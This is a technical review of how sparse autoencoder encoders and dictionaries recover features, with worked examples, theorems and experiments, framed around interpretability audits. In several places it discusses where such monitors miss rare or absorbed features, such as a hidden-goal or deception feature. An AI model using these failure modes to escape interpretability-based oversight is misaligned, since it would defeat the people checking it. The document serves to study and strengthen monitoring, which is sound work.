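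Large dictionaries need many more steps because each step must be smaller. The largest eigenvalue of DᵀD is at least N/d, or about 21 for the synthetic benchmark's 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, so η has to stay below 0.05. An encoder built from the first step with η = 1 uses a step size at least 20 times larger than the guarantee allows.

An SAE trained with an L1 penalty (a penalty on ‖a‖₁) therefore has the LASSO's objective but uses thresholding for inference. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that such an encoder struggles to approximate the LASSO. They argue that strong overlap between atoms makes the LASSO's code too sensitive to small changes in the activation for a shallow encoder to track.

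LISTA, a network that runs a fixed number of ISTA-like steps with learned weights, is an intermediate option. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* reports that LISTA's inventors matched the quality of more than 100 FISTA steps with 10 to 20 layers. Chaudhry and colleagues think such deep encoders require too much computation at the scale of language models. This objection is fair for training on billions of tokens, but weaker for an audit that re-encodes a few suspicious transcripts. A hundred FISTA steps take roughly 200 times as many multiplications as a one-pass encoder, and they need no new training. However, Vafaii and colleagues note that on an SAE's own dictionary, the learned atoms may limit what more steps can achieve.

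### Accurate strengths do not guarantee the right support

Convex methods have two kinds of guarantee. One limits the total error in the coefficients, and the other concerns the support.

The first kind relies on the restricted isometry property. Candès's 2008 condition required the property's constant δ to be below about 0.41 at order 2k. In *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, Cai and Zhang (2013) prove that δ below 1/√2, about 0.71, is enough for basis pursuit to recover every k-sparse code. They also prove that for any higher limit and large enough k, some dictionary meets the limit but basis pursuit fails to recover some k-sparse code.

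Their theorem also covers noise. Suppose that δ is 0.5, the noise has length at most ε, and the solver finds the code with the smallest sum of absolute values that leaves a remainder no longer than ε. The code's error is then at most about 12ε. When ε is 0.05, the bound is 0.59, so a feature of strength 0.4 could be lost completely, or many small false alarms could appear.

The guarantee for the support follows from the balance rule. Suppose there is no noise, all active strengths are positive, and the LASSO has found exactly the right atoms. Each active atom then has a dot product of λ with the remainder, which is itself a combination of active atoms. If the best approximation of an inactive atom is a weighted sum of the active ones, the inactive atom's dot product with the remainder is λ times the sum of the weights. If the weights sum to more than 1, this product exceeds λ, which contradicts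 the assumption that the atom stays out of the solution.

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, call this requirement the irrepresentable condition, because the active atoms must not represent an inactive one too well. They prove that it is almost necessary and sufficient for the LASSO to find the right support as data accumulate. If strengths can be negative, each weight is multiplied by the sign of its atom's strength before summing, and the sum must lie between −1 and 1.

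Tropp's exact recovery condition for OMP uses the same weights but adds up their absolute values, so it requires the irrepresentable condition to hold for every combination of signs. If an inactive atom has weights of 0.8 and −0.8 and both active strengths are positive, the plain sum is 0 and the LASSO leaves the atom out. The absolute values sum to 1.6, so OMP has no guarantee on that support. In activation B, both weights are 0.6, so the plain and absolute sums are both 1.2.

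Since λ cancels out of the condition, tuning it cannot remove the false alarm. Zhao and Yu demonstrate this with an irrelevant variable made from two relevant ones, each weighted 2/3, plus noise. When the relevant variables had strengths 2 and 3, the LASSO selected the irrelevant variable first and never dropped it, but with strengths −2 and 3, a suitable λ selected the correct variables. SAE codes have no negative strengths, so an atom that lies between two others can be falsely selected whenever both are active.

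Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, also states a second condition, which prevents misses: every active coefficient must remain nonzero after the penalty shrinks it. This condition does depend on λ. When the active atoms are orthogonal, λ must be smaller than the weakest strength.

Noise makes the two requirements conflict. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate, its largest dot product with any of 16,000 atoms is typically about 4σ. If the weights for each inactive atom summed to 0.3, as they do for atom 3 in activation A, keeping all the inactive atoms out would require 0.7λ to exceed 4σ. λ would then have to be nearly 6σ, and the LASSO would erase any feature weaker than that if its atom was at right angles to the other active atoms.

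### How often does the condition hold?

Zhao and Yu tested the condition on random correlation matrices, which in our terms describe N random atoms in N dimensions. With 256 atoms, the condition held in 19.5% of 1,000 draws when 32 atoms were active, and in none when 64 were active.

The synthetic benchmark has more atoms per dimension but far fewer active features per dimension. A rough calculation for random atoms at its size, with 34 active and no negative strengths, gives a 97% chance that a given support satisfies the condition. Chaudhry and colleagues say that overcomplete language-model dictionaries necessarily violate it. That is too strong, because the condition applies to a particular support, not to the whole dictionary. A dictionary can satisfy it for most combinations of features and violate it for those that include two neighbours of a blended atom.

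Wainwright proves that the LASSO with a random dictionary has a sharp threshold in the number of dimensions, which is about 700 for the benchmark's 34 active features. The probability that the LASSO finds the support approaches one above this threshold and zero below it. At the benchmark's size, the LASSO's limit is about 37 active features, compared with about 115 for basis pursuit.

Basis pursuit does so much better because it leaves no residual for an inactive atom to correlate with. An auditor could get most of this benefit from the LASSO on noiseless data by making λ tiny and discarding tiny coefficients, but on noisy data a tiny λ would cause the LASSO to select many false atoms.

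### Three encoders on two activations

In activation A, atom 2 is at right angles to the other two atoms, so the LASSO gives it a coefficient of 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5 the LASSO returns (9.5, 0.5, 0), and at λ = 1 or more it sets atom 2's coefficient to zero. Atom 3's coefficient stays at zero as long as atom 1 is active, because atom 3's dot product with the remainder is 0.3λ, below the threshold of λ.

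In activation B the solution for λ below 0.63 is

(1 − 1.43λ, 0.9 − 1.43λ, 0.71λ)

At λ = 0.1 the coefficients are about (0.857, 0.757, 0.071). Both true features survive, but atom 3 appears as a small false alarm. Including it lowers the penalty because one unit of atom 3 replaces 0.6 units of each of the others, which reduces the sum of coefficients by 0.2. The extra error grows with the square of the amount of atom 3, so including a small amount always lowers the total objective.

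As λ decreases, the LASSO selects atoms in the same order as OMP. Atom 3 enters at λ = 1.14, atom 1 at 0.79 and atom 2 at 0.63. Unlike OMP, the LASSO can reduce atom 3's coefficient again as the others grow, but this requires a small λ. At λ = 0.5, which works well for activation A, atom 3 is still the strongest feature in the code for activation B.

The table compares the encoders. TopK uses the atoms as its reading vectors, and OMP takes two steps, which is the true number of active features.

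| Encoder | Activation A, true code (10, 1, 0) | Activation B, true code (1, 0.9, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 2 | (10, 0, 3): misses atom 2, false alarm on atom 3 | (1, 0, 1.14): misses atom 2, false alarm on atom 3 |
| OMP, two steps | (10, 1, 0): exact | (0.49, 0, 0.84): misses atom 2, false alarm on atom 3 |
| LASSO, λ = 0.1 | (9.9, 0.9, 0): right atoms, strengths slightly low | (0.86, 0.76, 0.07): no miss, weak false alarm on atom 3 |
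| LASSO, λ = 0.5 | (9.5, 0.5, 0): right atoms, atom 2 at half strength | (0.29, 0.19, 0.36): no miss, strong false alarm on atom 3 |

No encoder gets both activations right. OMP is best on A, and the LASSO with a small λ is best on B if misses matter most. A third OMP step would fix B, but an auditor would have to know that this step was fitting a feature and not noise. Discarding LASSO coefficients below 0.1 would also fix B, but the auditor would have to know that no real feature was that weak.

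### Shrinkage falls hardest on weak features

The LASSO underestimates feature strengths even when it finds the right atoms, an effect statisticians call shrinkage. When the atoms are at right angles, every active coefficient shrinks by the same amount, λ. In activation A at λ = 0.5, the strong feature loses 5% of its strength and the weak one loses half. The proportional loss depends on a feature's strength, not how often it appears, so shrinkage by itself affects weak features rather than rare ones.

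SAEs trained with an L1 penalty have the same problem. Gao and colleagues measured it by freezing the atoms that an SAE had selected for each activation and refitting only their strengths, without allowing negative values. The refit raised the strengths in the L1-trained ReLU SAE on average. For a TopK SAE, which trains without the penalty, the changes were smaller and went equally in both directions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test. Strengths in the L1-trained SAE rose by nearly a quarter, which closed 91% of its reconstruction gap, while the TopK SAE's average strength did not change.

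*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* warns that shrinkage affects any use that ranks or thresholds features by strength. Anthropic's monitoring rule is less affected than most, because it compares each feature's highest value with a calibration set for that feature, and subtracting a constant from both leaves the ranking unchanged. The greater danger for an audit is that a weak feature's coefficient shrinks to zero, and refitting on a frozen support cannot restore it. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, refitting closed only part of the gap between the ReLU and TopK SAEs, so shrinkage was not the ReLU SAE's only problem.

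Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced one remedy, the Gated SAE, in 2024. Its encoder computes two scores for each atom. The first determines whether the atom is active, and the second sets its strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the first, so it no longer pulls down the reported strengths. But the penalty still affects which atoms are active, so a Gated SAE can leave out a weak feature.

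Gao and colleagues describe several other remedies. Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey proposed learning a scale factor for each atom after training. This corrects the average, but shrinkage subtracts the same amount from strong and weak activations, so one factor cannot correct both. If the shrinkage is 0.5, a feature needs a factor of about 1.05 when its true strength is 10 and 2 when it is 1. JumpReLU and TopK avoid the subtraction. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, TopK had the best overall balance between reconstruction and the number of active atoms, but that balance is little evidence of how well it recovers weak features.

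Another approach changes the shape of the penalty. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes p-annealing, which replaces |a| with |a|ᵖ and lowers p from 1 towards zero during training. Once p falls below 1, the penalty is no longer convex. At p = 0.5, a small increase in a coefficient of 10 adds about a tenth as much penalty as the same increase in a coefficient of 0.1, so strong features shrink very little while weak ones are pushed harder towards zero. In tests on Pythia-160M, a small language model, p-annealing alone left about 27% of 4,096 atoms dead, meaning they never became active. Adding a method that aligns each reading vector with its atom reduced the share to near zero.

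Chaudhry and colleagues combine a small penalty on squared coefficients with an L1 penalty that varies by atom. In a synthetic test with 1,024 strongly overlapping atoms in 256 dimensions, their SAE had about 41% dead atoms, compared with over 95% for TopK. The comparison disadvantages TopK, because none of the SAEs used the extra training loss that normally revives TopK's dead atoms.

Their method penalises an atom more when its average activity is lower. This is a risk for audits because it suppresses rare real atoms as well as spurious ones. Suppose one feature appears on one token in 100,000 at strength 10, and another appears on one token in ten at strength 1. The first has a thousandth of the second's average activity, so its penalty could be up to 1,000 times higher, depending on the settings and subject to a cap.

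The L1 penalty also has a benefit that its replacements lack. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the direction along which a model's activations vary most. A TopK SAE can represent that direction with one atom, or with several partly aligned atoms whose other components cancel. Both reconstruct it equally well, so separate training runs can settle on different solutions. An L1 penalty favours the single atom because several partly aligned atoms need larger coefficients in total. In five runs on GPT-2, adding the penalty to TopK made the learned atoms more similar between runs, including in their components outside that direction. But 73% of the 50 most important features were still partly aligned with that direction at the strongest penalty, down from 93.6% without it.

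The preference for a small sum of coefficients also keeps atom 3 in the code for activation B. This preference makes the code less redundant when several atoms represent one feature, but less clear when a single atom represents two features.

### False discoveries begin early

Shrinkage can create false alarms even without a blended atom such as atom 3. Su, Bogdan and Candès studied the LASSO in conditions that should suit it in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (2015). In our terms, one experiment had 1,000 random atoms in 1,010 dimensions, with 200 of them active at equal strength and very little noise. They lowered λ gradually and recorded the order in which atoms entered the solution.

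On average, only 32 of the 200 true features entered the solution before the first false one. By the time the solution contained every true feature, an average of 15% of its atoms were false, and each of the 100 runs had at least 22 false atoms. The LASSO made these errors even though the data contained enough information to identify the true features. There were slightly more dimensions than atoms, so ordinary least squares was possible, and its 200 largest coefficients belonged to the 200 true features.

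Su and colleagues attribute the errors to "shrinkage noise". When half of the true features have entered, λ is still about as large as their strengths, so their coefficients are far too low and the remainder still contains much of their contribution. With many active features, these leftovers together act much like random noise, and some inactive atoms match it well enough to enter. OMP avoids this problem because its refit removes the selected atoms' contributions completely.

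If a fixed share of all atoms is active, then as the problem grows the LASSO provably faces a trade-off between misses and false alarms, whatever the value of λ. When the miss rate is below a certain level, the share of false alarms must exceed a definite minimum, even without noise and however strong the features are. A penalty on the number of active atoms can avoid the trade-off when the features are strong enough, but solving that problem exactly may take exponential time. Simple thresholding has the same weakness as the LASSO, because interference between features grows with their strength.

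Language-model codes are much sparser than one active atom in five, and Su and colleagues confirm that the LASSO can keep both missed and false features low when very few features are active. The transition to higher error comes at roughly d/(2 log N) active features. They tested a case at this limit, with 18 active features among 1,000 atoms in 250 dimensions. Without noise, the LASSO found the exact support in 75% of runs. With moderate noise, an average of 13.4% of the atoms it had selected were false by the time it had selected all 18 true ones.

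The synthetic benchmark is also close to its limit of about 40 active features, with about 34. The problem is worse for weak features, which typically enter only when λ has fallen to about their own strength. An auditor who lowers λ far enough to detect them also admits the false atoms that entered earlier.

### Stability selection and knockoffs

Statisticians have developed ways to limit false discoveries without knowing the truth. Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed stability selection in 2010. It runs the LASSO on many random halves of the data and keeps only the variables selected in a large share of the runs, because a chance match in one half often disappears in another. If each run selects q of N variables on average and the required share is π, the expected number of false selections is at most

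q²/((2π − 1)N)

The bound assumes that the LASSO treats all irrelevant variables alike and does better than random guessing. With 50 selections per run, 16,384 atoms and a required share of 90%, the bound is about 0.2.

Applying stability selection to a single activation would mean splitting its coordinates. Each half would have 384 of the benchmark's 768 dimensions, but the LASSO needs about 700 to find 34 active features, so the auditor would avoid false alarms but miss many more features. Stability selection is better suited to choosing the features that distinguish two sets of transcripts, because the data are then the transcripts, and an auditor can collect more of them.

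Knockoffs can be used for the same task. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable that has the same correlations with the other variables but no connection to the outcome once the real variables are known. The analyst fits a model to the real variables and the knockoffs together, then subtracts each knockoff's importance from that of its original. For an irrelevant variable, this difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative differences estimates how many of the large positive ones come from irrelevant variables.

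Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 atoms, trained on the small language model Pythia-70M. The data were 4,096 film-review sentences, and the outcome was whether each was labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 atoms with the highest average activity, created a knockoff for each, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to all 1,024 variables. Each variable's importance was the absolute value of its coefficient. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the procedure selected 129 features, so about 13 of them could be expected to be false.

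Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry genuine information about the task and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The test does not establish the claim about the rest, because a feature for film titles may be real but unrelated to sentiment, and a weakly informative feature can fail for lack of data. The guarantee also assumes that the knockoffs reproduce the joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, which fits poorly when the actual feature values are never negative and are often exactly zero.

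The filter on average activity is the more serious limitation for an audit. It removed over 98% of the atoms before the test began, and a rare feature would normally be among them. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the filter may miss rare but important features. The filter was necessary because the method needs more sentences than features to estimate the correlations.

The selection rule can also miss isolated features. It adds 1 to the count of large negative differences, divides by the count of large positive ones, and requires the result to be at most the target rate. At a target of 10%, it must therefore select at least ten features or none. If a hidden goal showed up in only one feature, the procedure could not select that feature alone, however strong the evidence for it.

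## Do encoders disagree because of inference or because of the dictionary?

Two encoders can disagree about an activation for two reasons. They may infer different codes from the same dictionary, as TopK, OMP and the LASSO do on activations A and B. Or they may use different dictionaries, so their codes refer to different atoms. Two SAEs trained on the same activations usually have different dictionaries, even if their encoders follow the same rule.

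In most experiments so far, the dictionary has been a larger problem than inference, and a slower encoder cannot fix it. The dictionary's flaws come partly from the trained encoder, because an SAE learns its atoms from the codes that its encoder returns.

### How the encoder shapes the dictionary

At each training step, atom i moves in proportion to aᵢ(x − Da), its coefficient multiplied by the remainder, so an atom with a coefficient of zero does not move. In activation A the true code is (10, 1, 0), but a TopK encoder with k = 2 returns (10, 0, 3), which leaves a remainder of (−0.9, 1, −2.86). Atom 2, which represents the missed feature, does not move. Atoms 1 and 3 both turn towards atom 2, because the remainder has a positive component in that direction. If the encoder makes this mistake often enough, the dictionary ends up with two atoms that each contain part of the missed feature.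 Training also adjusts the encoder, so it may correct the mistake before that happens.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes SAE training as two nested problems. The outer problem is to find a dictionary that reconstructs the activations well from sparse codes. The encoder solves the inner problem by returning the allowed vector closest to the scores. A ReLU encoder allows any vector without negative entries, and a TopK encoder also limits the number of positive entries to k. Because training can only use codes that the encoder can return, each design favours dictionaries that work well with the codes it allows.

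These rules also limit the set of activations on which an atom can be active. For a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, that set is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so such an atom can represent a concept cleanly only if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else. In a TopK encoder, the set also depends on the scores of the other atoms, so it can take more shapes. But every activation gets the same number of atoms, however complicated it is.

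Hindupur and colleagues tested both limits on synthetic clusters, each standing for one concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters near the origin, where no straight line could separate them from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms reached an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a line could separate, but none exceeded 0.5 for one that a line could not. Another test used five clusters in 128 dimensions, which varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions respectively. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded its number of directions, so with k = 32 it could reach that level for at most the first three clusters.

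Hindupur and colleagues then designed SpaDE, an encoder for such data that scores each atom by its distance from the activation and lets the number of active atoms vary. It reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster in the plane. The tests suited it, because each activation belonged to exactly one cluster, whereas in the standard model an activation is a sum of several features. But the result matters for an audit if safety-relevant concepts have several dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that refusal has several, with separate axes for hypothetical stories and role-play.

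The training objective also shapes the dictionary, even when the thresholding rule stays the same. An ordinary SAE's loss treats each patch of an image separately, although neighbouring patches often show the same object. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* adds terms to the loss that make part of the code vary smoothly between neighbours. On synthetic data with known concepts, this improved concept recovery in 288 of 300 settings. On a real image model, the features matched concepts better for all four thresholding rules tested, but reconstruction got worse. A standard language-model SAE's loss also treats each token separately, but the experiments covered only vision.

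### Different seeds, different features

The same SAE design can learn different dictionaries when only its starting weights change. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed that set those weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by reading vectors and matching by atoms gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases.

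On the small model Pythia-160M, two TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms, trained with different seeds, shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 atoms, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model's description of it predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, responded to fragments of words. An auditor who trained only the other SAE might have concluded that the model had no such feature.

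The most frequently active features tended to appear in all nine SAEs, and the least frequently active in only one. But between these extremes, many unshared features were active more often than typical shared ones, so an auditor cannot use frequency alone to tell which features would reappear with a different seed.

The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose used more atoms or a higher k, and rose when they trained for longer. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This fits the earlier finding that an L1 penalty favours representing a direction with one atom instead of several that partly cancel. But agreement between seeds does not prove that the features are right, because two SAEs can share the same bias.

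Some of the disagreement may arise because SAEs find the same structure but describe it with different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tested this with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds nearly always found the other 80. A feature in the plane reappeared in another SAE only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs agreed on the plane's location more than they would by chance.

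The uniqueness condition helps explain why. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so when two features in the plane are active together, other pairs of directions can produce the same activation. A slower encoder cannot tell which pair produced it, because the activation alone does not determine the pair. An auditor can still check whether an activation has a large component in the plane, and the result is more stable than the identity of the active atom.

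*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this research as finding that unstable features carry little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction. That is reassuring for a general description of a model but less so for an audit, because a rare feature also contributes little to an average.

Ghosh and colleagues also measured how much training data a stable dictionary needs by training four SAE designs on three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens, and 29% of those learned from 50 million, closely matched a feature learned from 500 million. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the one trained on 500 million. A developer who stopped training when reconstruction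 levelled off would stop long before the features stabilised.

SAEs trained on different amounts of the same data provably converge to the same features if the objective has a single best dictionary and training finds it. More data doesn't guarantee either condition. If two dictionaries satisfy the objective equally well, as with features in a plane, the choice between them can still depend on the seed.

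### How a specific feature absorbs a general one

Absorption is a dictionary problem that can look like an encoder's mistake. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may fail to fire on "short" because a feature for that particular word fires instead. The general feature then means "starts with S, except for certain words", and its usual examples don't show the exceptions.

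The sparsity objective favors absorption. Suppose a general feature has direction u, a specific one adds direction v at right angles to u, and both have strength 1. With separate atoms for u and v, an activation that contains both needs two atoms, each with a coefficient of 1. A single absorbed atom halfway between u and v can reconstruct the same activation with a coefficient of √2. This uses one fewer active atom in a TopK code and lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.41.

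Jin and colleagues propose a penalty on coefficients across a batch of inputs. It squares each atom's coefficients, sums them over the batch, takes the square root, and adds up the results for all atoms. The table shows this penalty for ten inputs, nine with only the general feature and one with both features.

| | Separate atoms | Absorbed atom |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms needed for the input with both features | 2 | 1 |
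| Total L1 penalty | 11 | 10.41 |
| Penalty across the batch | 4.16 | 4.41 |

Both ordinary measures of sparsity favour absorption, but the batch penalty favours separate atoms. If strengths are equal, it does so whenever the general feature appears more often alone than with the specific one. Jin and colleagues derive a more general condition and report that it held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorbed pairs in their trained SAEs. They apply the penalty only to atoms that point in similar directions, so that unrelated features stay separate. The method reduced absorption without making reconstruction worse, but it may not help with a concept that appears in the training text mostly in one specific form.

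Replacing the encoder does not undo absorption once it has happened. On the activation u + v, OMP selects the absorbed atom first because it scores 1.41, against 1 for the general atom, and this leaves no residual. The LASSO also selects the absorbed atom, even if the dictionary contains a separate atom for v. Even a perfect solver would leave the general feature at zero, because that code minimizes the objective.

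An auditor who suspects absorption can, with little extra computation, record the dot product of the activation with the general atom as well as the code. The dot product is still 1, the feature's full strength, so this would catch the case, but it would also bring back the false alarms caused by interference. The auditor could also monitor the specific features, but would first have to find them. A search that used general examples of deception might miss, for instance, a feature for one particular kind of fabricated result.

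### Training with the wrong L0

The number of atoms an SAE may use per activation, k, has a similar effect. If k is too low, absorption is the only way to reconstruct some activations well. With k = 1 in the example above, separate atoms for u and v leave half of u + v unexplained, while the absorbed atom explains all of it. With k = 2, separate atoms would also work, but in a real activation other features compete for the two places. Raising k after training does not separate features that were merged during training.

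If L0 is too high, the extra activations come from noise and interference. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained five kinds of SAE on the SynthSAEBench data at seven values of L0. For most designs, F1 peaked at one L0 and fell beyond it, while MCC stayed high. The atoms therefore still pointed in roughly the right directions, and it was mainly detection that got worse. A slower encoder or stricter thresholds might recover some of that loss.

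The right L0 is easy to find if you know the true features. In a language model nobody knows them, and reconstruction error gives little guidance because it normally keeps falling as L0 rises. An auditor could train SAEs at several values of L0 and check which features persist, but the seed experiments show that some features change with the random seed even when L0 is fixed.

### What happens when only the encoder changes

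The most direct way to separate the effect of inference from that of dictionary quality is to freeze a dictionary and try different encoders on it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did an early version of this in 2024 using gradient pursuit, a relative of OMP that needs less compute.

Mendoza-Smith ran the test on his expander SAEs, whose atoms each use only a few coordinates of the activation. On Pythia-70M, replacing the trained encoder with OMP, with the same number of active atoms, reduced the reconstruction error by 15 to 25% at every setting he tried. Two other iterative methods helped less. He suggests that OMP works better on activations that are not exactly sparse.

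He repeated the comparison at layer 12 of two larger models. The scores in the table measure how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. A score of 1 means no loss of performance, and 0 means the model performs as badly as it does when the activation is set to zero.

| Model and frozen dictionary | Number of atoms | Trained encoder | OMP |
|---|---|---|---|
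| Qwen2.5-3B, 7 coordinates per atom | 16,384 | 0.828 | 0.901 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 102 coordinates per atom | 16,384 | 0.919 | 0.933 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary atoms | 816 | 0.945 | 0.952 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 7 coordinates per atom | 16,384 | 0.608 | 0.726 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 102 coordinates per atom | 16,384 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary atoms | 816 | 0.873 | 0.880 |

OMP hardly improved the ordinary dictionaries, but this does not show that ordinary SAEs have good encoders. Mendoza-Smith gave these dictionaries few atoms so that they would store as many numbers as the expander dictionaries. With only 816 atoms in 2,048 dimensions, a linear map can recover each coefficient without interference from the others, which left little for OMP to correct. The expander SAEs' encoders must use the atoms themselves as reading vectors, so OMP's large gains on the expander dictionaries partly reflect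 weak encoders.

On one graphics card, OMP was also roughly 140 times slower than the trained encoder, processing about 13,000 tokens per second compared with about 1.8 million. At that speed, OMP takes about eight seconds to re-encode a flagged transcript of 100,000 tokens. Running it on everything a model writes would take far more compute.

All of these gains are in reconstruction, or in predictions made from the reconstruction. Some evidence suggests that better inference also helps with concepts. Sun and colleagues (2026), as reported in a review by Vafaii and colleagues, found that solving fully or partly for each code on Pythia-160M made it easier to target one concept without affecting others. But neither experiment allowed a check of the codes against the true features.

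### A test with withheld combinations

*Stop Probing, Start Coding*, by Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, makes that check on synthetic data. Some features never appear together during training, a difficulty that resembles an audit's. The smallest version has three features in two dimensions. The training data pair feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, while the test data pair feature 1 with feature 3.

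The larger versions use the same design with 50 to 10,000 features, usually with ten active at a time and strengths between 0 and 1. When feature 1 is active, the other active features come only from the first half of the list in training and only from the second half in the test. The task is to tell whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. A method that relies on the features that usually accompany feature 1 in training will do well there and badly in the test.

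Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared four ways to obtain a code:

- FISTA, an iterative solver for the LASSO, on the true dictionary
- FISTA on a dictionary from classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for the codes and updating the atoms
- FISTA on the frozen dictionary of a trained SAE
- the SAE's own encoder

FISTA on the true dictionary recovered the features almost perfectly at every size. A classifier trained on its codes was right about 97% of the time on the withheld combinations. The activations therefore contained enough information to recover the features, and a solver with the right dictionary could handle new combinations.

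Classical dictionary learning worked well up to about 500 features. On withheld combinations, a classifier using its codes was 92% accurate, compared with 83% for a linear probe, which classifies from the raw activations. At 10,000 features, the MCC between learned and true coefficients had fallen to about 0.3. The method did about equally badly on familiar and withheld combinations, which suggests that it had learned the wrong atoms, not that it relied on features appearing in familiar combinations.

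The SAEs' codes usually had an MCC between 0.15 and 0.4, and replacing the encoder with FISTA left it in about the same range. With 5,000 features, the average cosine between a learned atom and its true counterpart was only about 0.2 to 0.35. Rescaling the atoms made no difference, because their lengths were already right and their directions were wrong.

The SAE encoders also selected the wrong atoms. With 5,000 features and ten active, a ReLU SAE activated about 120 atoms, about 1% of them correct. A TopK SAE activated the right number, but only 3% were correct. These figures do not separate the encoder's errors from the dictionary's, because there is hardly a correct selection to make when the atoms point in the wrong directions.

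The paper's main text concludes that changing the encoder does not meaningfully help, but the results in its appendix are more mixed. The main comparison used a penalty of λ = 0.1 for FISTA, 1,000 times the value used to train the SAEs. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried other values, the best one raised MCC with 5,000 features from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, a real improvement but still far below what FISTA achieves with the true dictionary.

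TopK was an exception at small sizes. With 100 features, its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true atoms, and FISTA on its dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87 on withheld combinations. In a separate experiment of the same size, the TopK encoder's codes levelled off at an MCC of about 0.35 to 0.45, even on familiar combinations. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but they suggest that replacing the encoder can help a lot when the dictionary is good.

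Classical dictionary learning also needed fewer rounds of updates when it started from a good SAE dictionary. It reached an MCC of 0.94 within five rounds from the TopK atoms, compared with about 50 from random atoms. This advantage disappeared with 5,000 or more features.

Classical methods may have failed at large sizes because each feature appeared too rarely in the training data, not because they cannot handle large dictionaries. These experiments used 5,000 training examples at every size. With ten active features per example, each of 100 features appears about 500 times, but each of 10,000 features appears only about five times. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the amount of data only with 100 features, where classical dictionary learning improved from an MCC of about 0.5 with 100 examples to 0.98 with 1,000.

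In that test, increasing the data to as many as 100,000 examples improved the ReLU and TopK SAEs only slightly, while JumpReLU fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. This decline suggests that the training settings were poorly suited to JumpReLU, so the experiment may understate what a carefully tuned SAE could achieve.

A more powerful encoder did not solve the problem of new combinations either. In the three-feature version, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the SAE's encoder, which then recovered familiar combinations almost perfectly. But when features 1 and 3 appeared together, it assigned every activation to one of the two pairs from its training data. This is the paper's clearest case of an inference failure that matters for safety, since an auditor would have seen an excellent score on ordinary data and a confident wrong answer on the unusual case.

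The paper also tests real models, but without withholding combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark holds back known combinations in natural text. On eight text-classification tasks with activations from Gemma-2-2B, a classifier on the codes from FISTA with a learned dictionary averaged 95.79% accuracy, compared with 94.63% for a TopK SAE and 95.62% for a linear probe on the raw activations. On Pythia-70M, FISTA scored 92.38%, while an SAE and the probe both scored 92.21%.

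These results show that iterative inference with 16,384 atoms is practical and keeps slightly more useful information than the TopK code. The dictionary and the encoder both changed at once, so the results cannot show which improvement was responsible. The lead over a plain linear probe is only 0.17 percentage points, and the tasks were common, such as sorting news stories and reviews, so they provide little evidence about rare or unusual features.

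### Why the swap experiments seem to disagree

Mendoza-Smith found a clear benefit from changing the encoder, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues mostly found little, but they measured different things. SynthSAEBench showed with matching-pursuit SAEs that a greedy encoder can reduce reconstruction error by using atoms that do not correspond to features.

The directions of the atoms determine how much a better solver can reveal. Suppose a feature is active alone at strength 1, and the closest atom has a cosine of 0.25 with it. The best coefficient for that atom is 0.25, which explains only 6% of the activation's squared length. A solver has to use other atoms to explain the remaining 94%, and each of them is a false alarm. If the cosine is 0.93, the closest atom alone explains 86%, so a good solver has much less left to fit with other atoms.

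This also fits the experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, in which solving for each code helped with the true dictionary but barely helped with the SAE's own. A better encoder therefore helps most when the dictionary is good, and in that case it is reasonable to improve only the encoder.

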